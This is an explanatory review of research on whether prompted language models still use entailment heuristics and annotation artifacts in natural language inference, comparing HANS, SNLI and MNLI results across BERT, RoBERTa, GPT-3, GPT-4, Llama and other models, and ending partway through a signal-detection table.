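# Do prompted large language models still rely on entailment heuristics and annotation artifacts?

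## What are entailment heuristics, and why might prompting avoid them?

In natural language inference (NLI), a person or program labels the relationship between two short texts, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true when the premise is, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either. For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors." It contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch" because the dogs cannot run and sit at once. It is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" because it leaves open whether there is a stick.

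Researchers adopted the task as a test of language understanding because it seems to require knowledge of word meanings, grammar, negation, tense and the world. In 2018 and 2019, several groups found that models could answer many examples correctly with much less knowledge. Models trained on the standard datasets behaved as if they followed entailment heuristics, rules of thumb such as answering "entailment" whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. Other classifiers could often predict the label without seeing the premise at all. Most of these models were encoders, networks that turn a text into a list of numbers that a classifier uses to predict a label, and they were trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled pairs. A large language model can do the same task from a prompt, without such training, but it is far from clear that this removes the shortcuts.

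### The datasets

The example of the dogs in the field comes from the instructions for the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) showed crowd workers the caption of a photo, without the photo, and asked each to write three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) repeated the procedure to build the Multi-Genre corpus (MNLI), which has 433,000 pairs. Its premises come from ten genres of American English, including fiction, phone calls and government reports.

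Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) is much smaller, with about 2,500 training pairs according to *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024). It has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and the second covers both contradiction and neutral. For *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI), Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid workers to write hypotheses that a strong model would mislabel, and had other people check the labels. They then trained a stronger model on the results and repeated the process, for three rounds in total. Datasets made for earlier models are still used to evaluate large language models, as *Lost in Inference* (2024) does with the SNLI and MNLI development sets.

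### Heuristics built on shared words

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI relied on superficial features of sentence structure, and built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to check. HANS targets three heuristics, each a special case of the one before. A model using the lexical-overlap heuristic assumes that a premise entails any hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise, in any order. The subsequence heuristic applies only when the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise. The constituent heuristic applies only when that run is also a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause.

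| Heuristic | Entailed, so the heuristic is right | Not entailed, so the heuristic is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
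| Constituent | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

In the last row nearly everything hangs on the opening word. "Before" commits the speaker to the actor's having slept, and "if" does not.

For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one, 30 templates in all. A template is a sentence with slots, such as "The [noun] near the [noun] [verb]", which a program fills from a small vocabulary that includes nouns like "lawyer", "actor" and "judge". With 1,000 examples from each template, HANS has 30,000 pairs, half of them entailed. The examples for a broader heuristic exclude anything that a narrower one would cover, so the scores for the three heuristics can be told apart. The nouns and verbs also combine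 plausibly in either direction (a doctor may visit a lawyer, or a lawyer a doctor), so judging which hypothesis sounds more likely doesn't improve a model's score.

HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because its creators often could not tell contradiction from neutral. For example, "The judge helped the actor" suggests that the actor did not help the judge, but does not rule it out. For models that choose among three labels, the creators took the highest-scoring label and counted both contradiction and neutral as non-entailment.

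A model that always follows the lexical-overlap heuristic would answer "entailment" for all 30,000 HANS pairs, because every hypothesis in HANS consists of words from its premise. It would get all 15,000 entailed pairs right and all 15,000 others wrong, for an overall accuracy of 50%. A coin toss would also score 50%, so HANS results need separate accuracies for the two halves to distinguish the heuristic from guessing. Chance accuracy isn't always the same on both halves. A model that picks at random among three labels scores about 33% on the entailed pairs and 67% on the others, because two of the three labels count as non-entailment.

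The best-known result concerns BERT, an encoder that Google pretrained on a large body of text. After fine-tuning (further training) on MNLI's labelled pairs, BERT scored 84% on the MNLI test set. Its results on HANS were close to what the heuristics alone would produce. Averaged over the three heuristics, it scored about 97% on entailed pairs and 12% on the rest, or roughly 55% overall. When the hypothesis swapped subject and object, as in the example of the doctors and the lawyer, it got 0% right.

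That was a single training run. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the classifier's starting weights and the order of the training examples. The 100 models all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their scores on HANS varied more widely.

| Heuristic | Entailed pairs: single run | Entailed pairs: mean of 100 | Non-entailed pairs: single run | Non-entailed pairs: mean of 100, with range |
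|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 96% | 16% | 28%, from 5% to 55% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 99% | 4% | 5%, from 1% to 14% |
| Constituent | 98% | 99% | 16% | 13%, from 3% to 24% |

On subject-object swaps alone, the runs scored from 0% to 66%, so I would not rely much on a comparison between a prompted model and "BERT's score on HANS" without knowing which BERT run produced that score.

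HANS is not easy for people either. Crowd workers averaged 76%, even after the researchers excluded more than half of the participants for failing control questions, while three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers were about equally accurate on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), so their mistakes probably didn't come from assuming entailment whenever the second sentence reused words from the first.

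BERT learned the lexical-overlap heuristic largely because of its training data, MNLI. The training set contains 2,158 pairs that support the heuristic and 261 that contradict it, so a model that follows the heuristic is right in 89% of the cases where it applies. Of the 261 counterexamples, 133 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis ("I don't care", "I care"), and a model can learn these as a separate rule about negation and keep the heuristic. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training set, BERT's accuracy rose to 100% on all six parts of HANS. Some of this gain came from learning the templates. In further runs that withheld certain templates from training, BERT still handled subject-object swaps perfectly but scored 0% on the withheld passives. Even so, BERT was evidently able to learn the difference between overlap and entailment, and MNLI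 has few examples that require a model to do so.

### Labels that the hypothesis gives away

The other kind of shortcut needs no premise. Researchers look for it by training a hypothesis-only baseline, which is a classifier trained on hypotheses and their labels without the premises. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses a recent version, in which an encoder turns the hypothesis into a vector z and the probabilities of the three labels are softmax(Uz + c). The encoder and the weights U and c are all fitted to the labelled data. If the labels depended on how the two sentences relate, such a classifier should do little better than always guessing the most frequent label, which is right about a third of the time on SNLI.

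A classifier that sees only the hypothesis can do far better than one that always guesses the most frequent label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a sentence as a bag of words and word pairs. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly, against 34.3% for the most frequent label. On the MNLI genres that also appear in training, it reached 53.9% against 35.4%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, got 69.0% on SNLI with a neural sentence encoder and tested the same approach on nine other datasets. It beat the most frequent label on six of the ten, with the largest relative gains on SNLI and MNLI, the two datasets for which people had been asked to write the hypotheses.

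The writing to order is the likely culprit. A worker who must produce three sentences per caption, quickly, settles into routines. The cheapest way to write something false about a photo is to say that nobody is there, or that whoever is there is asleep. Poliak and colleagues measured how strongly a word w points to a label l by its conditional frequency,

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w),

and found that "Nobody" went with contradiction every time it occurred in their SNLI sample, and "sleeping" 88% of the time. For neutral hypotheses workers tended to add a reason or a purpose, which left words like "because" as a cue. For entailed ones they went vaguer, from "dog" to "animal" and from an exact number to "some". Gururangan and colleagues pointed out that the worked example in SNLI's instructions does several of these things itself: it turns dogs into "animals outdoors", drops the number,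 and gives the puppies a stick to catch. Negation is not in that example, and the workers seem to have come to it on their own.

The same routines contribute to the word-overlap heuristic. One quick way to write an entailed sentence is to delete words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses.

A cue can exist in the data without a model that sees both sentences relying on it. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tested for this reliance in *HypoNLI*. They collected words and phrases that predict a label in the training data, then split off an "easy" set of test pairs, where every such phrase in the hypothesis points to the right label, and a "hard" set, where every one points to a wrong label. BERT fine-tuned on SNLI scored 90.5% on the full test set, 98.2% on the easy pairs and 71.2% on the hard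 ones. RoBERTa, a stronger encoder of the same family, scored 98.9% on the easy pairs and 75.8% on the hard ones. Both models clearly used the premise too, or they would have done far worse on the hard pairs. The gap probably overstates their reliance on cues somewhat, because a cue can coincide with a sound inference, such as from "dog" to "animal". Gururangan and colleagues warned that removing the easy examples would also remove such inferences.

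A high hypothesis-only score can also come from legitimate use of world knowledge. One of the datasets that Poliak and colleagues examined contains hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", which anyone who knows what experts and campaigns are can label without a premise. Accuracy alone can't distinguish this knowledge from a learned association between "Nobody" and contradiction. The distinction matters much more for a language model trained on a large part of the web than it did for the classifiers of 2018.

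### What changes when a model is prompted

In fine-tuning, the training program compares the model's output for each labelled sentence pair with the label, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. BERT went through MNLI's 392,702 training pairs three times. Prompting does not change the weights. In zero-shot prompting, the user writes only the premise, the hypothesis and a question such as "Does the second sentence follow from the first?", and the model continues the text. In few-shot prompting, the user first adds a few solved examples with their labels, called demonstrations. These affect the answer only as part of the input text and do not carry over to the next prompt.

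The prompted model may be a base model, trained only to predict the next word of ordinary text, or an instruction-tuned model, trained further on many tasks phrased as instructions. Base models may not answer a question when given one, which is one reason to include demonstrations in the prompt. Instruction-tuned models usually answer without them.

There are two common ways to get a label out. One is to compare the scores that the model gives to particular words as the next word of the text. For RTE, *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) takes the score s of "True" to stand for entailment and that of "False" for non-entailment, and turns the pair into probabilities:

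P(entailment) = exp(s_True) / (exp(s_True) + exp(s_False)).

Scoring only the label words always yields an answer, but the result then depends partly on which words are chosen, since a model may favour "True" over "False" for reasons unrelated to the sentence pair. The other method is to let the model write freely and look for a label in its reply. This is closer to how people use these systems, but it requires a rule for replies that fit no label. With either method, the experimenter also decides whether to offer two labels or three, and that choice alone changes the chance level on HANS.

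I think the argument that prompting should avoid the old artifacts is fairly strong as far as it goes. "Nobody" signals contradiction because of how SNLI's crowd workers wrote, not because of how English works. An encoder learns the association because fine-tuning rewards any feature that lowers the error, hundreds of thousands of times over. A model whose weights were never fitted to SNLI has had no comparable opportunity to learn it, and could hardly infer from four or eight demonstrations that "sleeping" goes with contradiction 88% of the time. The HANS results support the same argument. BERT failed every subject-object swap in the original run even though, as McCoy and colleagues noted, other tests had found that the same pretrained model does well on grammar that requires telling subjects from objects. They attributed the failure mostly to MNLI, so a model that isn't fine-tuned on MNLI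 might make better use of what it knows about grammar.

The argument is weaker for word overlap than for hypothesis-only cues. Overlap is plausibly a fair guide to entailment outside the datasets too, since a sentence that reuses another's words often restates it, and a model could learn that regularity from ordinary prose. People can make a similar error without learning it from a crowdsourced corpus. In one experiment that McCoy and colleagues cite, some participants who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" then said that Jerry had played the violin.

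A prompted model may also have already been trained on NLI datasets. SNLI, MNLI and HANS have been free to download for years, labels included, so their text may be in the model's pretraining data. A model that had memorised test pairs could answer them without using the heuristic. Instruction tuning is a more direct route for the shortcuts to enter the model. If the training mixture contains SNLI or MNLI rewritten as instructions, the model has been fine-tuned on those datasets, including the patterns crowd workers left in them, before anyone prompts it. The NLI pairs would be mixed with many other tasks, which might weaken the shortcuts, but only testing can show by how much.

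Demonstrations can reintroduce a shortcut even if the model's weights don't encode it. Eight examples drawn from SNLI come with their artifacts. If all the contradictions happen to contain "not", or every entailed hypothesis copies its premise's words, the prompt supports a rule that doesn't hold for the task in general. The labels alone might also bias the model, since six entailments out of eight could make it more likely to predict entailment next.

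## Do prompted models still infer entailment from shared words?

Many prompted models still infer entailment from shared words, though less crudely than BERT did. The stronger models of 2023 and 2024 usually recognized that "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors". BERT scored 0% on pairs of this kind in its original run. The stronger models did much worse when the hypothesis was an unbroken stretch of the premise, as with "The senator near the lawyer danced" and "The lawyer danced". Weaker models often failed on both kinds of pair, and so did one fairly strong model when the prompt changed.

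The evidence comes from HANS, in tests where the model gives its label without first writing out any reasoning. A score of 97/64 means 97% accuracy on entailed pairs and 64% on non-entailed ones. A model that always followed the heuristics would score 100/0.

### A very large base model in 2022

*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test of this kind by Microsoft and NVIDIA on Megatron-Turing NLG, a base model with 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3. The model answered "True" or "False" for all 30,000 HANS pairs. The researchers took the demonstrations from a separate HANS training set and left out any that shared a template with the test pair, so the model could not copy the answer to a near-identical sentence.

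GPT-2, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, never did significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing, however many demonstrations it received. Megatron-Turing reached 70.2% with two demonstrations. Some of the benefit came from showing the model the answer format. Without demonstrations, it gave "True" and "False" a combined probability of only about 70% as the next word, and with two that rose to 100%.

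By default, Smith and colleagues found, the model was very susceptible to all three heuristics. They then used 32 demonstrations and shifted the predicted probabilities to offset the model's general preference for one label. Their results for this corrected version list the accuracy on each of the 30 templates. Averaging the five templates for each heuristic and label gives these figures, and the last column follows from the other two:

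| Heuristic | Entailed pairs | Non-entailed pairs | Share of all pairs labelled "entailment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 63.8% | 97.5% | 33% |
| Subsequence | 84.0% | 60.9% | 62% |
| Constituent | 76.1% | 70.3% | 53% |

On the lexical overlap part of HANS, the model mostly made the opposite error from the one the heuristic would cause. It rejected more than a third of the hypotheses that followed from the premise and accepted fewer than 3% of those that did not. BERT, averaged over 100 training runs, was correct on 96% of the hypotheses that followed and 28% of those that did not.

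Over all 30 templates, the corrected model answered "entailment" 49% of the time, almost exactly the true share, so the table can't show how far the model would lean towards "entailment" without the correction. But the model gave that answer nearly twice as often on subsequence pairs as on lexical-overlap pairs, although half of each group is entailed. A single shift applied to every pair could not produce this difference, so the model was evidently sensitive to whether the hypothesis appeared word for word in the premise.

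The templates give a finer picture, because several constructions appear in both an entailed and a non-entailed version.

| Construction | Entailed version | Accuracy | Non-entailed version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause under a verb | The president remembered that the actors performed. → The actors performed. | 82% | The professors claimed that the scientist advised the tourist. → The scientist advised the tourist. | 80% |
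| Clause after "because" or "if" | Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors. → The banker ran. | 79% | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. | 81% |
| Main clause next to such a clause | Although the secretaries slept, the judges danced. → The judges danced. | 55% | Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned. → The doctors resigned. | 65% |
| Adverb | Without a doubt the managers advised the lawyers. → The managers advised the lawyers. | 93% | Supposedly the managers advised the lawyers. → The managers advised the lawyers. | 70% |
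| Passive | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | 75% | The senators were helped by the managers. → The senators helped the managers. | 95% |

The first two rows are good evidence that the model used more than shared words. The two versions have much the same structure and differ mainly in a word like "remembered" or "claimed", yet the model got about 80% right on both. It did little better than guessing in the third row, where the hypothesis is the main clause.

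The model's results on conjunctions surprised Smith and colleagues. "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors" entails "The secretaries saw the actors", but the model answered "entailment" for only 46% of such pairs. It gave that answer for under 1% of the non-entailed conjunctions in the lexical-overlap set. It did distinguish the two groups, but it had a strong bias against answering "entailment" for either.

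The lowest score, 26%, came from sentences like "The managers heard the secretary resigned", with the hypothesis "The managers heard the secretary." The next lowest among the non-entailed templates, 47%, came from sentences like "The banker paid in the museum believed the artists", with the hypothesis "The banker paid in the museum." People misread these sentences too, because the opening words seem to make a complete statement until another verb appears. An error here therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model merely matched words. However, the model also got a quarter of the pairs like "The senator near the lawyer danced" wrong, and those sentences don't have a misleading opening.

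### GPT-3 and the encoders

GPT-3 had the same weak spots. *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (Si, Gan and colleagues, 2022) compared it with RoBERTa, the stronger relative of BERT. On the subsequence and constituent parts of HANS, GPT-3 still had large gaps in accuracy between the pairs that support the heuristic and the pairs that contradict it.

GPT-3's weights did not change in this comparison, so its result belongs with those of the other prompted models. Si and colleagues fine-tuned the baselines on labelled data but showed GPT-3 only a few demonstrations from it. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, a survey by Du, He and colleagues (2022), likewise describes the comparison as few-shot prompting for GPT-3 against standard fine-tuning for BERT and RoBERTa. Mueller and colleagues, who ran their own HANS experiment in 2023, wrote that both GPT-3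 and RoBERTa had been trained on MNLI before the test, and in an appendix they called it fine-tuning, but this is true only of RoBERTa.

The survey also reports that GPT-3 was slightly less accurate than the encoders on ordinary test data, including MNLI, but more accurate on most of the harder tests, which were HANS and a set of paraphrase pairs with scrambled words. Si and colleagues found a similar pattern on adversarial test sets, which are inputs from standard tasks altered to mislead models. GPT-3 scored 78.1% on ordinary MNLI pairs, compared with 89.8% for RoBERTa, but 56.4% on the altered pairs, compared with 45.2% for RoBERTa. Prompting evidently gave some protection against misleading inputs, but the gaps on the two harder parts of HANS remained.

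RoBERTa also matters because BERT is easy to outperform. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) reports that the smaller version of RoBERTa, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 74.1% on HANS. Averaged over both labels, it scored 88.5% on lexical overlap, 70.0% on constituents and 63.9% on subsequences. For the larger version, *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) reports 99.9% and 56.2% on the two halves of HANS. The only sensible reading is that the higher figure is for the entailed half.

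An encoder trained directly on MNLI had therefore largely overcome the lexical overlap heuristic by 2020, but it had trouble with the same two heuristics as Megatron-Turing and GPT-3 did later. The 2020 study attributed the improvement over BERT to RoBERTa's larger pretraining data. If that is right, a prompted model's good score on lexical overlap may be due as much to pretraining as to the absence of fine-tuning.

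### Ten models in 2023

Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023) made the broadest comparison of prompted models on equal terms, in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*. They tested six OpenAI models from GPT-3 to GPT-4, Google's PaLM and its instruction-tuned version Flan-PaLM, and Meta's Llama 2 and CodeLlama. Each prompt included eight demonstrations from MNLI. They tested the models on 600 HANS pairs, 100 for each combination of heuristic and label.

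The prompt gave the premise, followed by the yes-or-no question "Is it definitely true that [hypothesis]?" The word "definitely" helps because it limits the question to what must be true. With a looser question, the model might answer based on what is likely. Random guessing would score 50% on each half of the test.

The table gives the direct-answer scores, with BERT's means over 100 fine-tuning runs for comparison.

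| Model | Entailed, all | Non-entailed, all | Non-entailed: lexical overlap | Non-entailed: subsequence | Non-entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-001) | 56% | 82% | 86% | 76% | 85% |
| GPT-3.5 (code-davinci-002) | 92% | 81% | 99% | 70% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) | 72% | 91% | 98% | 86% | 88% |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 97% | 70% | 99% | 50% | 61% |
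| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 82% | 39% | 82% | 27% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 64% | 94% | 48% | 49% |
| PaLM | 98% | 60% | 97% | 57% | 27% |
| Flan-PaLM | 100% | 39% | 78% | 36% | 3% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 94% | 68% | 99% | 78% | 27% |
| CodeLlama (34B) | 89% | 69% | 96% | 56% | 55% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 98% | 15% | 28% | 5% | 13% |

The clearest result in the literature on prompted models and HANS is in the lexical-overlap column. All ten models scored at least 78%, and seven scored 94% or more, while BERT averaged 28%, so none of the ten was simply answering "yes" whenever the words matched.

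The other two columns are much more uneven. Llama 2 was right on 99% of the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs, 78% of the subsequence pairs and 27% of the constituent pairs. It usually rejected hypotheses that rearranged the premise, but it mostly labeled "The actor slept" as entailed by "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist." Flan-PaLM rejected only 3% of the non-entailed constituent hypotheses and accepted every entailed one. On that part of the test, it followed the heuristic more closely than BERT did on average. GPT-4 was close to chance on the non-entailed pairs in the two harder sets, at 48% and 49%, but was right on at least 98% of the entailed ones.

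Not every model erred in the direction the heuristics predict. The oldest of the ten, text-davinci-001, missed 44% of the entailed pairs and only 18% of the others. Its accuracy over the whole test was about 69%, about the same as Flan-PaLM's, although the two models made opposite kinds of mistake. The best overall result was 92/81, from code-davinci-002, a base model trained on text and program code.

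Mueller and colleagues concluded that large language models are susceptible to the heuristics, but less so than smaller models fine-tuned on MNLI. This is clearly true of BERT, but the comparison with RoBERTa is closer. The larger RoBERTa's 56% on non-entailed pairs would put it above Flan-PaLM and GPT-3.5-Turbo and not far below PaLM and GPT-4. GPT-4's average over both labels was higher than the smaller RoBERTa's by about 5 points on lexical overlap, 10 on subsequences and 4 on constituents. Those gains are modest for a much larger model, though GPT-4 was given only eight labelled pairs, while RoBERTa was fine-tuned on nearly 400,000.

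Small differences between these models' scores mean little. Each score is based on 100 pairs, so a result near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the pairs come from only five templates and those within a template are nearly identical. A model that mishandles one template can lose 20 points. The difference between 99% and 27% for Llama 2 is far too large to explain this way, but the scores are too imprecise to rank text-davinci-003 against CodeLlama.

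### With and without demonstrations

All the scores so far depend on demonstrations. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested eight models with no demonstrations and with three drawn at random from MNLI. Their Shortcut Suite, which tests for several kinds of shortcut, includes 3,000 HANS pairs for each heuristic, divided equally between labels and templates. Each cell in the table gives the percentage accuracy on entailed pairs, then on non-entailed pairs.

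| Model | Lexical overlap: none | Lexical overlap: three | Subsequence: none | Subsequence: three | Constituent: none | Constituent: three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97/100 | 97/99 | 96/74 | 91/71 | 97/80 | 94/92 |
| Gemini-Pro | 81/98 | 95/93 | 89/49 | 94/37 | 78/47 | 96/30 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 70/84 | 93/39 | 59/58 | 91/23 | 68/40 | 97/9 |
| Mistral-7B | 54/96 | 84/85 | 58/74 | 73/58 | 49/76 | 72/48 |
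| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 77/40 | 67/75 | 73/46 | 53/60 | 61/25 | 56/33 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 99/42 | 98/49 | 100/6 | 87/12 | 96/1 | 92/12 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 67/41 | 100/4 | 62/54 | 100/3 | 78/35 | 100/2 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 75/42 | 100/0 | 82/26 | 100/0 | 79/15 | 100/0 |

GPT-4 is well ahead of the other models. It made almost no errors on lexical overlap with either prompt. It did worst on the subsequence set, where it accepted more than a quarter of the hypotheses that did not follow. Gemini-Pro, an earlier Google model, showed a similar pattern with larger gaps. ChatGLM3-6B, a small model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, answered "entailment" to every HANS pair when given three demonstrations. It was then right on 35.6% of the ordinary MNLI pairs, barely better than chance among three labels, so its HANS result is little evidence of reliance on word overlap in particular.

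GPT-3.5-Turbo changed the most among the better-known models. Adding three ordinary MNLI examples to the prompt cut its accuracy on non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs from 83.8% to 38.7%. The same examples raised its MNLI accuracy from 56.7% to 61.7%, so a developer who checked only MNLI would have concluded that the examples helped.

On the two harder sets, the demonstrations hardly affected how well GPT-3.5-Turbo separated the labels. Its accuracy, averaged over the entailed and non-entailed halves, went from 58% to 57% on subsequences and from 54% to 53% on constituents. The model gained accuracy on entailed pairs but lost about as much on the others, which looks more like a general shift towards answering "entailment" than a new rule about shared words. Its average fell substantially only on lexical overlap, from 77% to 66%. The smallest Llama 2 model shifted the other way, rejecting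 far more of the false lexical-overlap hypotheses with demonstrations than without.

Some of the low scores may be worse than they look. Yuan and colleagues describe Gemini-Pro's 47.2% on non-entailed constituent pairs as below the 50% expected from guessing. But the prompt they print for a HANS pair offers all three NLI labels. If the direct-answer prompts did the same, guessing would probably have scored 67%, because two of the three labels would count as correct.

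They also ran two Llama 3 models without demonstrations. Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 94/97 on lexical overlap, 100/40 on subsequences and 84/11 on constituents. The 8B model scored 84/89, 88/48 and 79/40 on the same three. Both did well on lexical overlap and poorly on the other two heuristics, the same order as in most of the 2023 results.

### How much depends on the prompt

Both studies tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, and their results agree only in part. GPT-4 did well on lexical overlap each time, but its accuracy on non-entailed constituent pairs was 49% with the eight demonstrations of Mueller and colleagues, 80% with none and 92% with the three of Yuan and colleagues. With demonstrations, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored about 9% on non-entailed constituents and 23% to 27% on subsequences in both studies, but its score on lexical overlap was 82% in one and 39% in the other.

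The two studies differ in the number and choice of demonstrations, the wording of the question and possibly the version of the model. The available answers may also matter. "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" leaves it unknown whether the actor slept, and a prompt that lists "neutral" as an option gives the model an obvious way to express that, unlike a prompt that allows only yes or no. Neither study tested this explanation. A difference of 40 points between two reasonable prompts is as large as most of the differences between models, so a statement like "GPT-4 follows the constituent heuristic" is too strong unless it specifies the prompt.

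On HANS, GPT-4 scored about 90% without demonstrations, averaged over the three heuristics and both labels, compared with 76% for McCoy and colleagues' crowd workers and 97% for their three linguists. GPT-4 beat the crowd workers on both entailed and non-entailed pairs. But the crowd workers made about as many mistakes on entailed pairs as on the rest, whereas GPT-4's mistakes were mostly false "entailment" answers on subsequences and constituents. GPT-4 therefore still showed a trace of the heuristics, which the crowd workers did not.

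### Later models

Later studies rarely report results for each label. *Lost in Inference* tests larger and newer base models, including Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and three models from Mistral. The models chose between lettered answers. Without demonstrations, they did poorly on HANS and most of the other NLI datasets. One demonstration improved their results greatly, but adding more than three or four helped little. Within each family, the larger models were clearly more accurate.

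These are overall accuracies, so they don't show what kind of errors a model makes on HANS. *Lost in Inference* also drew its demonstrations at random from the benchmark's own data, so a prompt could contain a pair built on the same template as the test item. Smith and colleagues had avoided this because it raises the score. The improvement with demonstrations may therefore come partly from recognising templates, and it would be unfair to compare these scores with scores from MNLI demonstrations.

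The same paper gives better evidence on whether models could have memorised HANS. The researchers trained two models on a known body of text and searched it for runs of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) that also occur in the test items. For HANS they found next to none, and no sign that such overlap inflated the scores. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because many HANS sentences have fewer than eight words, so the search could miss a copy in a different layout, and it covered only the training data of those two models. No comparable check exists for closed models like GPT-4. Mueller and colleagues report output from Bard, a Google chatbot they did not otherwise use, stating that it had seen HANS, but such output is weak evidence of what was in the training data.

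Small recent models can still do badly on HANS. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) tested Gemma 3 1B, an instruction-tuned Google model with one billion parameters, using the prompt and demonstrations from *Lost in Inference*. The model scored 52.3%.

They focused mainly on the parts of a model that link words across a sentence, such as "who" and the verb it belongs to in "The man knows who the teacher liked." When they amplified those parts by half, the HANS score rose to 54.9%, and when they weakened them by a fifth, it fell to 51.6%. The changes are small, but they fit the idea that better tracking of sentence structure helps a model with HANS. The original 52.3% could come from a model that answers "entailment" nearly every time or from one that guesses.

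None of these studies tested a frontier model from 2025 or 2026. The strongest model for which they report scores by label is GPT-4, which in its better results had no trouble with lexical overlap but was wrong on roughly a quarter of the non-entailed subsequence pairs. Much more capable models have appeared since, and they probably do better. But Llama 3 still scored very low on constituents, as Llama 2 had, so newer models may keep this weakness even if they are better overall. Running HANS on a current model and scoring each label separately would test this with little effort.

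## Is a low score a word-overlap heuristic or a preference for one answer?

A model could score 100% on HANS's entailment examples and 0% on its non-entailment examples either because it answers "entailment" whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, or because it always answers "entailment". HANS scores can't distinguish these explanations because every hypothesis reuses the premise's words, leaving no low-overlap pairs for comparison. The distinction matters in practice because a developer can offset a general preference for one label by adjusting the label scores, but that would not stop a model from misreading particular sentences.

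Most prompted models score somewhere between 100/0 and 100/100, so it helps to measure separately how well a model distinguishes entailed pairs from the rest and how readily it answers "entailment".

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgments, provides both measures. It treats the model as if it placed each pair on a scale of evidence for entailment and answered "entailment" above some threshold. The hit rate H is the share of entailed pairs that the model labels "entailment", which is its accuracy on that half of HANS. The false-alarm rate F is the share of non-entailed pairs that it labels "entailment", or 100% minus its accuracy on the other half. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas:

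d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average evidence for entailed and for non-entailed pairs, and it is 0 if the model cannot tell them apart. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. It is negative if the model is biased toward answering "entailment" and positive if it is biased against that answer.

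In the tests by Mueller and colleagues, text-davinci-002 scored 72% on entailed pairs and 91% on non-entailed pairs, so H is 72% and F is 9%. The z values are 0.58 and −1.34, which give a d′ of 1.9 and a c of +0.4. GPT-4 scored 97% and 64%, so H is 97% and F is 36%, which give a d′ of 2.2 and a c of −0.8. The two models were about equally good at telling the pairs apart, but text-davinci-002 leaned toward answering "not entailed" and GPT-4 toward answering "entailed". As a result, text-davinci-002 looks much better than GPT-4 if only the non-entailed pairs are counted.

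The same calculation changes the picture for other models:

| Model or group | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 56% | 18% | 1.1 | +0.4 |
| text-davinci-002 | 72% | 9% | 1.9 | +0.4 |
| code-davinci-002 | 92% | 19% | 2.3 | −0.3 |
| text-davinci-003 | 97% | 30% | 2.4 | −0.7 |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 36% | 2.2 | −0.8 |
| PaLM | 98% | 40% | 2.3 | −0.9 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 82% | 61% | 0.6 | −0.6 |
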